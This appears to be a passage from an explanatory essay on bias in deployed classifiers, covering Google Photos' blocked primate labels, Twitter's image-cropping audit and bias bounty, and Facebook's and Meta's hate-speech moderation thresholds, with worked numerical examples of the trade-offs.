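If the harm of a wrong label is ten times the benefit of a right one, the app should show the label only when it is at least 91% likely to be right. If the harm is a million times the benefit, that minimum rises to 99.9999%.

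An example with mostly invented numbers shows what this means for a photo service. People upload more than 6 billion photos a day to Google Photos, according to *Ask Photos* (Selier, 2024). Suppose 2 billion of them show people, and the classifier labels one in 10 million of those as an ape, which makes 200 insults a day. Suppose also that 60,000 of the day's photos actually show apes, that each correct ape label is worth one cent to the photo's owner, and that each insult does $10,000 of combined harm to the person and the company.

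| Share of photos of people labelled as apes | Insults a day | Harm a day | Value of correct labels a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 200 | $2 million | $600 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2 | $20,000 | $600 |
| 1 in 33 billion | 0.06 | $600 | $600 |

Deleting the label loses $600 a day. Keeping it breaks even only if the engineers make the error more than 3,000 times rarer, not counting the cost of their work. They could also hardly prove that they had succeeded. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 33 billion, they would have to check about 100 billion photos of people, or 50 days of uploads, and find no errors.

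The result depends heavily on the ratio of harm to benefit. If each insult did only $100 of harm, a 33-fold improvement would be enough, and a good team might manage that. The calculation also counts only one label, but better recognition of dark-skinned people would improve many other labels and searches, which would strengthen the case for repair.

Google took a less drastic approach with another label. In 2020 its Vision service, which labels images for other companies' software, classified a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When somebody put a light overlay on the hand, the label changed to "tool". Google apologised, and afterwards Vision displayed "gun" only when its confidence was high, according to Kayser-Bril. A higher threshold keeps the label for clear pictures, but it doesn't stop errors that the model makes with high confidence. For "gorilla", the threshold would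 have to be so close to 100% that a classifier's scores would probably not be accurate enough to apply it. Google could also have hidden the label whenever a photo contained a person, but that would have required the app to recognise the person, which it had failed to do.

### What journalists found in 2018 and 2023

In January 2018 the magazine Wired reported that Google Photos still couldn't find gorillas. DIYPhotography's *There, I fixed it* reports that a Google spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the company had blocked "gorilla" in 2015 and, more recently, "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". The spokesperson said that image labelling was still early technology and "nowhere near perfect".

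The New York Times repeated the test in May 2023 with 44 images of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the photos showed primates. The newspaper also tested rival apps, including Apple Photos, which was accurate for particular animals but failed on most primates. Its search for "gorilla" worked only when the word appeared in a picture, for example on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. According to PetaPixel, Google said that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

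Apple's gap was older than that test. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (October 2019), a post on Apple's support forum, an iPhone user complained that searching for "monkey" found nothing, while searching for "animals" returned all the animals, monkeys included. The phone had evidently recognised the monkeys as animals, so Apple had probably withheld the specific label.

Searching a collection of 44 photos can show that a search term returns nothing, but not whether the underlying model still confuses people with apes, because the block hides both correct and incorrect results. Evidence on that has to come from products without the block, and there is little of it. In May 2021 Kayser-Bril tested Google Vision on cartoon characters, and in most cases darkening a character's skin was enough to make the service label it as an animal. Google called the first such result "unacceptable"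 and said several teams were investigating. However, cartoons are a poor guide to photographs, and nobody outside Google knows how closely Vision's models resembled those in Photos.

### Photo search since Gemini

In 2024 Google announced Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini models to answer questions such as what somebody ate on a trip. Google later said it had built the older search into Ask Photos, so that simple searches get quick results while Gemini works on harder ones. Since July 2026, users who have opted in have been able to switch between the two on the results page (Mangalam, 2026, *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*).

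Nobody appears to have published a test of the primate words since May 2023, so it isn't clear whether the block is still in place. The Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* says it was still there "nearly a decade later", but gives no test. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints from users in June 2026 that Ask Photos struggled to find a photo of a monkey at the zoo. The old block could be the cause, but users had many other complaints about the new search, so it may have missed the photo for another reason.

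Google Photos still blocks some words. In August 2026, a user found that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing in either kind of search, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026). Searching for "hemp" brought up the weed pictures. Blocking words is less reliable when a model can interpret whole sentences, because people can describe a gorilla without using the word. If Google wanted to keep the primate block in Ask Photos, it would also have to consider questions like "What animals did I see at the zoo?", where the model's answer could include the word even though the question doesn't.

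### A responsible choice or a patch?

The block can be defended on the grounds that it prevented a serious insult and inconvenienced few people. Nearly half a billion people were using search in Photos every month when Google began early access to Ask Photos, but probably few of them needed to find an ape, and those who did could scroll through their photos. The CLIP results also suggest that the risk of such an insult remained in 2021. DIYPhotography mocked Google for removing labels instead of fixing the software, but concluded that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

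Critics object that Google treated a stopgap as a solution. The Markup, which investigates technology companies, wrote that two years after the error became public Google "had only patched over the problem". An article in The Conversation, which publishes essays by academics, accepted that switching a function off may be a fine short-term response, but argued that in the long term it makes the internet less welcoming and less useful for women and people of colour. An app that is bad at recognising dark-skinned people will also fail them in searches unrelated to apes, and deleting a label doesn't fix those searches. Deleting it does prevent embarrassing screenshots, which were the main outside pressure on Google to improve the recognition itself.

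Both sides can therefore accept what Google did in the first week. They disagree about the following years, and the public evidence can't settle the disagreement. Google may have greatly improved its models and kept the block because even a very rare repeat would be intolerable, or it may have done little. In 2023 it gave a judgement about risk but no error rate. It could have kept the label hidden from users while testing the classifier on a large and varied set of photos, then published the results by skin tone. Twitter published such measurements in 2021, when it stopped cropping photos automatically.

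## Twitter's image cropping: a company audits itself

Twitter's measurements concerned a minor feature, the photo previews in its timeline. It cropped photos to keep the previews a consistent size and to fit more tweets on a screen. At first, its software centred each preview on the most prominent face it found, or on the middle of the picture if it found none. In a January 2018 engineering post, Twitter admitted that the software often missed faces and sometimes detected faces that weren't there. The company replaced it with a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first.

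Twitter trained the model on three public collections of eye-tracking data, which record where people look in a picture. The model laid a grid over each new picture and scored every point. Faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast tended to score high. The cropping software then placed the preview around the highest-scoring point, or around the middle if the left and right halves had nearly the same scores. The person posting the picture couldn't change the result.

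### What users found in September 2020

Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face and had erased him from the picture. Madland posted a screenshot of the two of them side by side, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, even after he swapped the two sides.

Other users began their own tests. The programmer Tony Arcieri put Barack Obama at one end of a long picture and Senator Mitch McConnell at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. In the next test, Obama's blue tie and McConnell's red one were swapped to see whether tie color explained the result, but the preview still showed McConnell. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an informal audit, in which users proposed explanations and devised experiments to rule them out.

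These tests ruled out position and tie colour as explanations for one pair of photos. They couldn't show how often the model preferred white faces in general, and people are more likely to share striking results. One user ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photos on a plain white background, and the model favoured Black faces. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, considered that experiment too small to settle the question.

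Twitter also had an earlier warning. In January 2019, a researcher noticed that the preview of a picture of two women and two men, shared by the news site VentureBeat, cut off both women's heads. Few people took up the complaint.

### Why the test before launch had found nothing

Twitter replied that it had tested the model for racial and gender bias before launch and had found none. Its *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes the test. Staff joined two faces from different groups into one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 200 times for each pair of groups, such as white and Black or male and female.

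With 200 trials, chance alone can move the result by about 7 percentage points either way. The later audit found that the model chose the white face 54% of the time, and a 200-trial test would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a preference of that size. Around 1,200 trials would have raised the chance to 80%. The extra trials would have taken little work, because the software's output shows which face it chose and nobody has to label anything. Twitter also conceded that it should have published the test at launch, when outsiders could have pointed out how small it was.

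A bigger test would still have covered only the groups and kinds of pictures its designers had thought of. Shen and colleagues mention another product team that spent many months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software, then learned from users that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

### The audit

Two members of Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, Yee and Tantipongpipat, carried out the new audit with Mishra, who worked on content research. They used photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records many people's sex and ethnic group, so they didn't need software to guess either. They divided the celebrities into four groups by ethnic group and sex. The smallest had 213 white women and the largest had 1,348 Black men.

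As in the original test, they joined two randomly chosen photos and recorded which person contained the highest-scoring point, but this time they made 10,000 draws for each pair of groups. Their standard was demographic parity, which here means that each group should win half the time. The paper gives the figure for white women and Black men, and Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the others as differences from 50%:

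| Comparison | Group chosen more often | Share of draws it won |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |
| White women and Black men | White women | 63.5% |

A result of 54% to 46% means that the model chose the Black person about 15% less often than the white one. That difference is real but far smaller than the viral examples suggested. Users had also posted cases in which the model chose men over women, but over thousands of pairs it favored women.

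Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of one percentage point. This covers the random pairing of photos within their collection, but not the chance that other photos would have given different results. If each photo had one fixed score, a rough calculation gives a wider margin, accounting for the choice of photos, of about 3 points for the comparison of white and Black men and 4 to 5 points for white and Black women. The 7-point gap among women would still be outside the margin, but the 2-point gap among men might not be.

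To look for causes, the researchers then scaled all the photos to the same height, which made little difference. They also scored each photo separately and compared the scores. This turned the preference for white men into a preference for Black men and shrank the preference for white women, but the preference for women remained. The racial gap therefore depended partly on what else was in the picture.

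Yee and colleagues speculate that the cause is contrast. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. Contrast would also explain why the 92 trials on a white background favoured Black faces. They add that make-up may increase the contrast in women's faces. They didn't examine whether the eye-tracking data were biased. They also argue that a technical cause such as contrast doesn't excuse the outcome, because engineers developed photography around white skin.

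The researchers also investigated complaints that the model cropped pictures to women's bodies instead of their heads. They chose 100 photos of men and 100 of women that seemed likely to be cropped this way, because each was tall enough to show a body and had more than one high-scoring region. For each sex, at most 3 of the 100 previews missed the head, and those centred on things like the number on a sports shirt. Ten more photos of each sex, with more exposed skin, gave similar results. With samples this small, 3 misses in 100 could mean a true rate as high as 8 or 9%, and users uploaded millions of images a day.

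### How picking the top score magnifies a small difference

A model can score two faces almost equally and still produce a completely one-sided result, because the preview has room for only one of them. Suppose person A scores 0.51 and person B scores 0.49. If the software chose at random in proportion to their scores, A would appear in 51% of previews. Twitter's software always chose the highest score, so A would appear in all of them. Yee and colleagues call this argmax bias, after the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.

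The same rule magnifies differences between groups. Suppose that group A's photos score 0.51 on average and group B's 0.49, and that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a random pair, the chance that A's photo has the higher score is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.51-0.49}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The less the scores vary within each group, the more often the small average difference decides the outcome:

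| Standard deviation within each group | A's share if the top score wins | A's share if the choice is proportional to score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 56% | 51% |
| 0.05 | 61% | 51% |
| 0.02 | 76% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 51% |

Sharing adds to the effect, because everyone who uploads the same picture gets the same preview, and a few pictures reach an enormous audience. If a popular account posts a photo of two prizewinners, millions of people may see only one of them. The researchers illustrate the problem with a VentureBeat picture of several AI experts, apparently the one behind the complaint of January 2019. Its top and bottom halves score nearly the same, and using the second-highest-scoring point instead of the highest moves the preview from the bottom to the top.

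Yee and colleagues didn't measure exactly how much of the 54% or 58% came from the selection rule and how much from the scores, leaving that to later work. But the mechanism applies to any system that turns close scores into a single choice, and engineers can change the rule without retraining the model.

The obvious fixes have their own problems. If the software picks a point at random, with probability proportional to its score, the same photo can look different each time someone posts it, and some previews will show an unimportant corner. If it averages the positions of the highest-scoring points, a photo with a face at each end may get a preview of the empty space between them.

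### Why equal rates would not have been enough

Yee and colleagues argued that adjusting the model until every group was chosen half the time, even if engineers could have managed it, wouldn't have solved the problem, because whether a crop does harm depends on what the picture means. Being cropped out of a photo of two software engineers is a slight, but in a photo of two criminals it is worse to be the one chosen. Counting how often each group appears doesn't distinguish between these cases.

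The previews centred on sports shirts show the same difficulty. The audit found no sign that the model favoured women's bodies, but someone who sees a woman's torso without her head doesn't know that a shirt number caused the crop. Because the media have so often presented women as bodies, the picture can demean her even if the model crops men this way just as often.

They also objected more broadly to the assumption behind the model, that every picture has a best crop and that eye movements can reveal it. Where strangers look first is a proxy for what matters in a photo, and the photographer may have wanted to show something else. They therefore recommended showing the whole picture where possible, or letting the user choose the point to crop around. Choosing takes effort, and very long pictures look tiny when shown whole. A user can also crop someone out for bad reasons, but that user can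 then be held accountable for the decision.

The measurements corrected the impression that the model preferred men, and they suggested causes that nobody could have found from screenshots. But Twitter couldn't determine from them whether it should be cropping images automatically at all.

### Removing the model

Twitter had largely made that decision already. On 1 October 2020, months before the audit was finished, it promised to rely less on the model and give users more control. In March 2021, it began testing a change to its phone apps that showed photos with standard proportions in full. It launched the change for everyone in May, with an accurate preview for people writing a tweet. Twitter published the audit the same month and concluded that how to crop an image is "a decision best made by people".

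So the audit did more to justify the change than to cause it. The change was also unusually easy for a company to accept. Users in the trial liked the full pictures, and Twitter could do without the model, whereas Google could hardly run photo search without recognising what was in the photos. Even so, in September 2021 a spokesperson told Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021) that retiring the model was still "a work in progress", because the website and pictures of unusual shapes depended on it.

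### Paying outsiders to find more

Yee thought the audit was good but narrow, particularly because it reduced race to Black and white. Rumman Chowdhury, who had joined Twitter as director of the ethics team during the audit, proposed a public contest modelled on bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. The team had about four weeks to organise it and needed to satisfy the legal, security and marketing departments. It helped to remind colleagues that the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, supported the idea. It also helped that the cropping code was already public.

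The contest ran from 30 July to 6 August 2021 and offered five prizes of $500 to $3,500. Security flaws are fairly easy to judge because an attack either works or doesn't, but people disagree about what counts as harm. The team wrote a scoring system that gave different points for different kinds of harm and rewarded entrants for explaining why a bias would hurt a community.

Bogdan Kulynych, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, won first prize for comparing the model's scores for altered versions of faces. Making a face look younger, slimmer, more feminine or lighter-skinned tended to raise its score. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the other winners. One found that the model rarely chose people with white hair and also studied group photos that included people with disabilities. Others showed that it favored English over Arabic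 script in memes, and emojis with lighter skin over those with darker skin. The fifth winner showed that users could avoid the crop by adding a simple border to a picture.

Within a week, outsiders had documented biases about age, disability and language that Twitter had not looked for in either of its tests. Twitter concluded that the model had often learned these biases from the eye-tracking data. Other companies may have the same problem, because the data are public and saliency models are common. The outside study *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* examined cropping by Google and Apple as well as Twitter.

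The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, praised the scoring system but objected that it gave extra points for harms affecting more people, which discouraged work on harms to small groups such as trans people. AlgorithmWatch complained in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* that Twitter had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures, and that the prizes totaled only $7,000. Twitter's openness also brought it bad publicity. An NBC News headline described the algorithm as racist, "ageist, ableist and Islamophobic", and such coverage might deter other companies from inviting similar scrutiny.

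### The end of the team

The ethics team later audited more important systems. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, October 2022) examined a model that kept mildly abusive tweets out of recommendations. The team looked for words that were unusually common in tweets the model had wrongly flagged. These included "gay", "muslim" and "lesbian", as well as slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed and words such as "racist" that people use when objecting to abuse. Training on roughly 45,000 more labelled tweets reduced the disparities without making the model much worse overall.

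An audit of the timeline itself, the kind of system AlgorithmWatch had wanted Twitter to open, followed a month later. Twitter didn't record users' race, so Belli, Yee and colleagues (2022), in *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*, assigned tens of millions of American users to counties and used census data on each county's population. They compared these data with how widely the timeline showed residents' tweets, allowing for how often the residents tweeted and how many followers they had. They found no sign that the timeline gave less visibility to counties with larger Black populations. In counties where the white share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, about 1.5 percentage points fewer users had above-average visibility. The method can't show how individuals fared, since the most visible users in a largely Black county might all be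 white, and it didn't separate race from differences between urban and rural areas. The researchers released the county data so that others could extend the analysis.

By then Twitter had laid off nearly all of the team. Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022, and mass layoffs began on 3 November. Kristian Lum, one of the researchers on the county audit, wrote that the whole team "minus one was let go", according to Gizmodo (2022). Twitter dismissed its human rights team too. The layoffs were meant to save money and reportedly affected around half of the company's 7,500 staff, so they don't show that Musk singled out the auditors. Fortune (2023) reports that former employees told Wired the ethics team had been working on "important new research on political bias".

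The company, now called X, appears not to have published a comparable audit since, and outsiders are less able to do one themselves. Twitter had been one of the easiest platforms to study, but by May 2023 researchers were struggling to replace the data access they had lost as Musk tried to make money from the service, according to The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023). The feed code X has released doesn't replace that data, because repeating the county audit would also require knowing where users live and how many people saw their posts.

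## Facebook's hate-speech classifiers: a fix that managers cut back

Twitter's ethics team found that a model wrongly flagged harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" and "muslim". Facebook's hate-speech software made similar mistakes, and it deleted insults against white people and men more readily than the worst attacks on minorities. Facebook's researchers documented the imbalance and proposed a fix, but executives rejected most of it.

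### How the software deletes a post

In 2015, Facebook introduced software to detect hate speech. In mid-2019, the company began letting the software delete posts without prior human review, according to *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020).

The software deletes a post only when it rates the post as very likely to break the rules. If the rating is lower, it can show the post to fewer people or pass it to a reviewer. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021), Facebook's vice-president of integrity, defended the high threshold for deletion by arguing that a lower one would remove more posts by people who were describing or condemning hate speech.

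Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems found over 97% before any user complained, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. That rate leaves out the hate speech the company missed. If users post 100 attacks and Facebook removes five, all found by software, the rate is 100% even though 95 attacks are still online. According to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, an excerpt from a Wall Street Journal investigation, a senior engineer at the company estimated in 2019 that automated systems removed posts accounting for just 2% of the views of hate speech. Another team at the company put the figure at 3% to 5% in March 2021.

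Rosen replied that counting removals was the wrong way to judge the work. Facebook preferred prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of hate speech. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in nine months, to 0.05%. Both sets of figures can be right, since Facebook also reduced how many people saw suspicious posts it didn't delete. But prevalence counts a view of a mild insult the same as a view of a racist threat. It is also an average over all users, so it can be low while a small group sees a lot of abuse.

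### Why one rule had unequal effects

Facebook banned attacks based on race, sex, religion and similar characteristics, whichever group they targeted, so "White people are stupid" counted the same as an antisemitic slur. In November 2021 The Washington Post reported on the policy's effects, using internal documents and staff accounts. According to one document from April 2020, roughly 90% of the hate speech subject to removal consisted of contempt, disgust or statements of inferiority directed at white people and men, though the period this figure covered is unclear. By contrast, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful in 2019 was aimed at Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

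The researchers found several causes besides the rule. The software focused on mild but common phrases such as "men are pigs" more than on rarer, worse ones. Facebook had also decided not to let the software delete many slurs automatically, because it couldn't reliably distinguish attacks from friendly use within the targeted group.

A hypothetical example shows how these causes could produce a figure like 90%. Suppose users post 5,000 crude insults against men and white people, and 2,000 severe attacks on minorities. If 80% of the insults but only 20% of the attacks score above the software's confidence threshold for deletion, it deletes 4,000 insults and 400 attacks. About 91% of the deleted posts are then insults against men and white people, even though the same rule and threshold applied to every post.

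The severe posts in Facebook's research were probably also harder to recognise. One was a picture of a chimpanzee in a shirt, with a caption naming Michelle Obama. Neither the picture nor the caption is harmful alone. Another proposed putting motion-sensor machine guns on the border as "humanitarian assistance", without using a slur or naming a nationality. A classifier can learn to detect "men are pigs" from many nearly identical examples, but detecting the severe posts requires interpreting their meaning.

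The software also silenced some of the people it was supposed to protect. Black users often had to criticise white people to describe racism, and the software often deleted their posts. Dwoskin and colleagues spoke to one who had learned to write "wipipo" instead of "white people". On Instagram, which Facebook owns, researchers found that a system disabled the accounts of users whose activity suggested they were Black about 50% more often than those of users who seemed to be white. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* reports that employees told NBC News that managers had ordered them to stop studying the matter and not to share the result. A Facebook vice-president denied that the company had ignored research.

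Other companies' classifiers have the same weaknesses. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries and found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. All five missed hateful posts that avoided such words, and wrongly flagged both slurs that the targeted groups had reclaimed and replies to hate speech.

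### The project to rank attacks by severity

In 2019 Facebook asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech from the platform. Of the ten posts they judged worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected executives who were wary of offending conservatives to object, so they also visited white conservatives in Southern states, who made similar judgements. Staff called the work the "worst of the worst" project, or Project WoW.

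Ranking attacks by severity gives engineers a reason to set different deletion thresholds for different kinds of attack. As with Google Photos' labels, the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If missing an attack is nine times as harmful as wrongly deleting a post, the software should delete posts that have more than a 10% chance of being attacks. If the reverse is true, the threshold should be 90%. A company that treats "men are pigs" and a racist slur alike has to choose one threshold for both. However, a low threshold for racist slurs would also lead the software to delete more posts in which Black users quote or reclaim them.

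In December 2019, the team took a simpler proposal to executives. The software would automatically delete hate speech only if it targeted Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people or people of mixed race. It would also delete direct threats against anyone. Users could still report other attacks for human review. The researchers hoped to add more groups after retraining the software.

In February 2020 Joel Kaplan, then Facebook's head of global public policy, and other leaders rejected the most substantive changes. People familiar with the debate said the leaders thought the plan protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned that some "conservative partners" might object because they regarded hate toward trans people as an expression of opinion.

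The executives did approve one part, which Facebook announced to a small group of staff in October 2020. The software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. As a result, it deleted roughly 10,000 fewer posts a day, Dwoskin and colleagues report. Such comments still broke the rules, and users could report them. The change probably spared some Black users' posts about racism, but it did not help the software catch the severe attacks it was missing.

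Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company had adopted parts of the project after "rigorous internal discussion". He said that if it had adopted the whole project, Facebook would have automatically removed fewer comments such as statements that women are inferior or expressions of contempt for multiracial people. His objection about women is fair, since the plan would have left many insults against them for users to report. His objection about multiracial people is hard to reconcile with the Post's account, in which they were one of the five protected groups. Stone said that Kaplan, too, had objected because of the kinds of hate speech that would no longer be deleted automatically. He also pointed to the company's new bans on blackface and on claims that Jews control the media.

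Executives could have kept automatic deletion for women and Mexicans while improving detection of the worst attacks on everyone. This would have required new training examples and more work, and it isn't clear from the published accounts whether anyone estimated the cost. Former and current employees said Facebook often dismissed policies designed for particular groups or countries because it wanted one set of standards for billions of users.

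Facebook also didn't tell its outside critics what it had found. Laura Murphy, who led a civil rights audit that Facebook had commissioned, said the company told her it didn't record which groups hate speech targeted. Stone said Facebook had approached the audit with "transparency and openness".

### The team that worked on bias

Facebook also had a team that studied the social effects of its algorithms. It began in 2018 with five people under Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had helped spread machine learning throughout the company. The team later became part of a group called Responsible AI. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021), published in MIT Technology Review, describes the team's history and draws on interviews with Quiñonero, executives, and current and former staff, many of them anonymous.

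The team's early ideas included hiding extreme comments by default to reduce polarisation. In August 2018, Donald Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook and its rivals of suppressing conservatives. Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met Quiñonero to ask how to remove bias from the moderation models. Reducing bias became the team's priority, and its budget and staff grew. Hao argues that this work suited the company because it helped Facebook avoid regulation and accusations of partisanship, whereas limiting the spread of misinformation would have reduced engagement. Facebook replied that it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

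Krishna Gade, who managed engineering for the news feed from 2016 to 2018, told Hao that teams tested each new model on a small share of users and measured likes, comments and shares. If a model reduced engagement too much, they discarded it. This applied even to models meant to catch posts that broke Facebook's rules. A task force set up in 2017 found that reducing polarisation would also reduce engagement, and described some of its own proposals as "antigrowth". Most of them went no further. A former researcher recalled proposing to show less depressing material to users who seemed depressed, and leaders hesitating. Facebook said it could find no documentation of the proposal. Employees' pay also depended on completing projects, so they learned to drop ones that leaders resisted.

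Engagement matters because the feed still ranks the hate speech that the classifiers miss. Zuckerberg acknowledged in 2018 that posts tended to get more engagement the closer they came to breaking the rules, and he promised to demote those that came close. Without that demotion, ranking can cancel out the effect of removing posts. If the software deletes five of 100 equally popular attacks and the feed then shows each of the other 95 to 10% more people, total views rise by 4.5%. Hao found that Facebook had not assigned any team, including Responsible AI, to change the ranking models to limit misinformation. Facebook said that it divided this work among the teams with the relevant expertise.

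People at the company also disagreed about what fairness meant. Responsible AI built a tool called Fairness Flow, which compares a model's accuracy for different groups, but product teams didn't have to use it. Under its guidelines, if conservatives posted more misinformation than liberals, a fair detector should flag more of their posts, and vice versa. A former researcher told Hao that members of Kaplan's policy team instead wanted detectors to affect conservatives no more than liberals. They blocked a detector for medical misinformation that had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns.

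Suppose two groups each publish 1,000 posts, of which 30 are false in the first group and 10 in the second. A detector that catches 80% of the false posts in each group, with no false alarms, flags 24 posts from the first group and 8 from the second. To flag 8 in both groups, it would have to miss 22 of the first group's 30 false posts. To flag 24 in both, it would have to flag 16 more posts from the second group, at least 14 of them true. Either change makes the detector worse at finding misinformation.

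In the hate-speech debate, executives preferred to cover every group even though the effects were unequal. Yet Kaplan's team reportedly objected to a misinformation detector that applied one standard to everybody, because its effects were unequal. A spokesman for the policy team denied that it had a pattern of blocking such work and said the press had mischaracterised individual cases, but wouldn't comment on the record about retraining the misinformation models.

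Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that Hao's article was "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent", according to The Next Web's *Facebook AI boss Yann LeCun goes off in Twitter rant* (2021). He blamed American polarisation on cable news and talk radio, and said that polarisation had fallen in many other countries where people used Facebook just as much. The magazine that published Hao's article corrected a line suggesting that Kaplan had personally used Fairness Flow and clarified when one manager had joined, but did not change its account of how Facebook treated models that lowered engagement. In 2023 the company, by then called Meta, split up Responsible AI and moved most of its members to generative AI, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023).

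### Meta's change of enforcement in 2025

In January 2025 Zuckerberg said that Meta was removing too many harmless posts and announced changes to its automated filters. They would look only for illegal content and severe violations, and would need much higher confidence before deleting anything. Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported them. In the video, which *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2025) reproduces, Zuckerberg called this a trade-off that would "catch less bad stuff" but also delete fewer innocent people's posts and accounts. Meta relaxed its rules on immigration and gender at the same time. Kaplan said that Trump's return to office had created an opportunity to restore free expression.

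Evidence supported the complaint. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in every ten of the millions of items removed each day in December 2024 may have been removed by mistake. Black users had complained of such mistakes for years, so this wasn't only a conservative grievance.

Meta turned off some automated systems, raised thresholds and sometimes required several reviews before removal. It reported that it had halved mistakes in the United States by the end of March, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Part of that reduction could come from removing less, because a company that halves its removals also halves its mistakes, even if its filters are no more accurate. Meta acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 7.4 million a year earlier,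 according to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025).

A better measure is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts this share at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by mid-2026, which means about one removal in eleven on Facebook was still wrong.

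Meta says that the prevalence of most kinds of prohibited content hardly changed. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. Violent and graphic content increased more:

| Period | Prevalence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
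| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Work to reduce mistakes, then changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure roughly tripled in 18 months, but changes in labelling make it impossible to say how much of the increase users experienced. Meta also announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence, which could affect later comparisons. Meta reported no notable increase in hate speech, but it had rewritten its hate-speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Such posts no longer count as violations, so prevalence could stay level even if people saw more of them.

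### Why no threshold satisfies both complaints

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off on Twitter. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and found that 0.29% were hateful. The classifiers tested ranked hateful tweets fairly well, placing about half of them in the highest-scoring 3.2% of all tweets. But in a million tweets, that top 3.2% is about 32,000 tweets, of which only about 1,500 are hateful.

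The table extends this to other thresholds. It assumes that a million posts include 3,000 attacks and that the scores of harmless posts and attacks follow two overlapping bell curves, positioned to match the finding that half of the attacks fall in the top 3.2%.

| Threshold | Attacks removed | Attacks missed | Harmless posts removed | Share of removals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2,700 | 300 | 277,000 | 99% |
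| Medium | 1,500 | 1,500 | 31,000 | 95% |
| High | 300 | 2,700 | 810 | 73% |
| Very high | 60 | 2,940 | 43 | 42% |

People who complain about missed attacks want Facebook to move up the table, while people whose harmless posts have disappeared want it to move down, so any move that helps one group hurts the other. The table's numbers describe an illustrative classifier, not Meta's. Meta's figure of 91% correct removals covers all its rules, including ones against content that is easier to identify than hate speech. The trade-off runs in the same direction for any classifier whose scores for attacks and harmless posts overlap.

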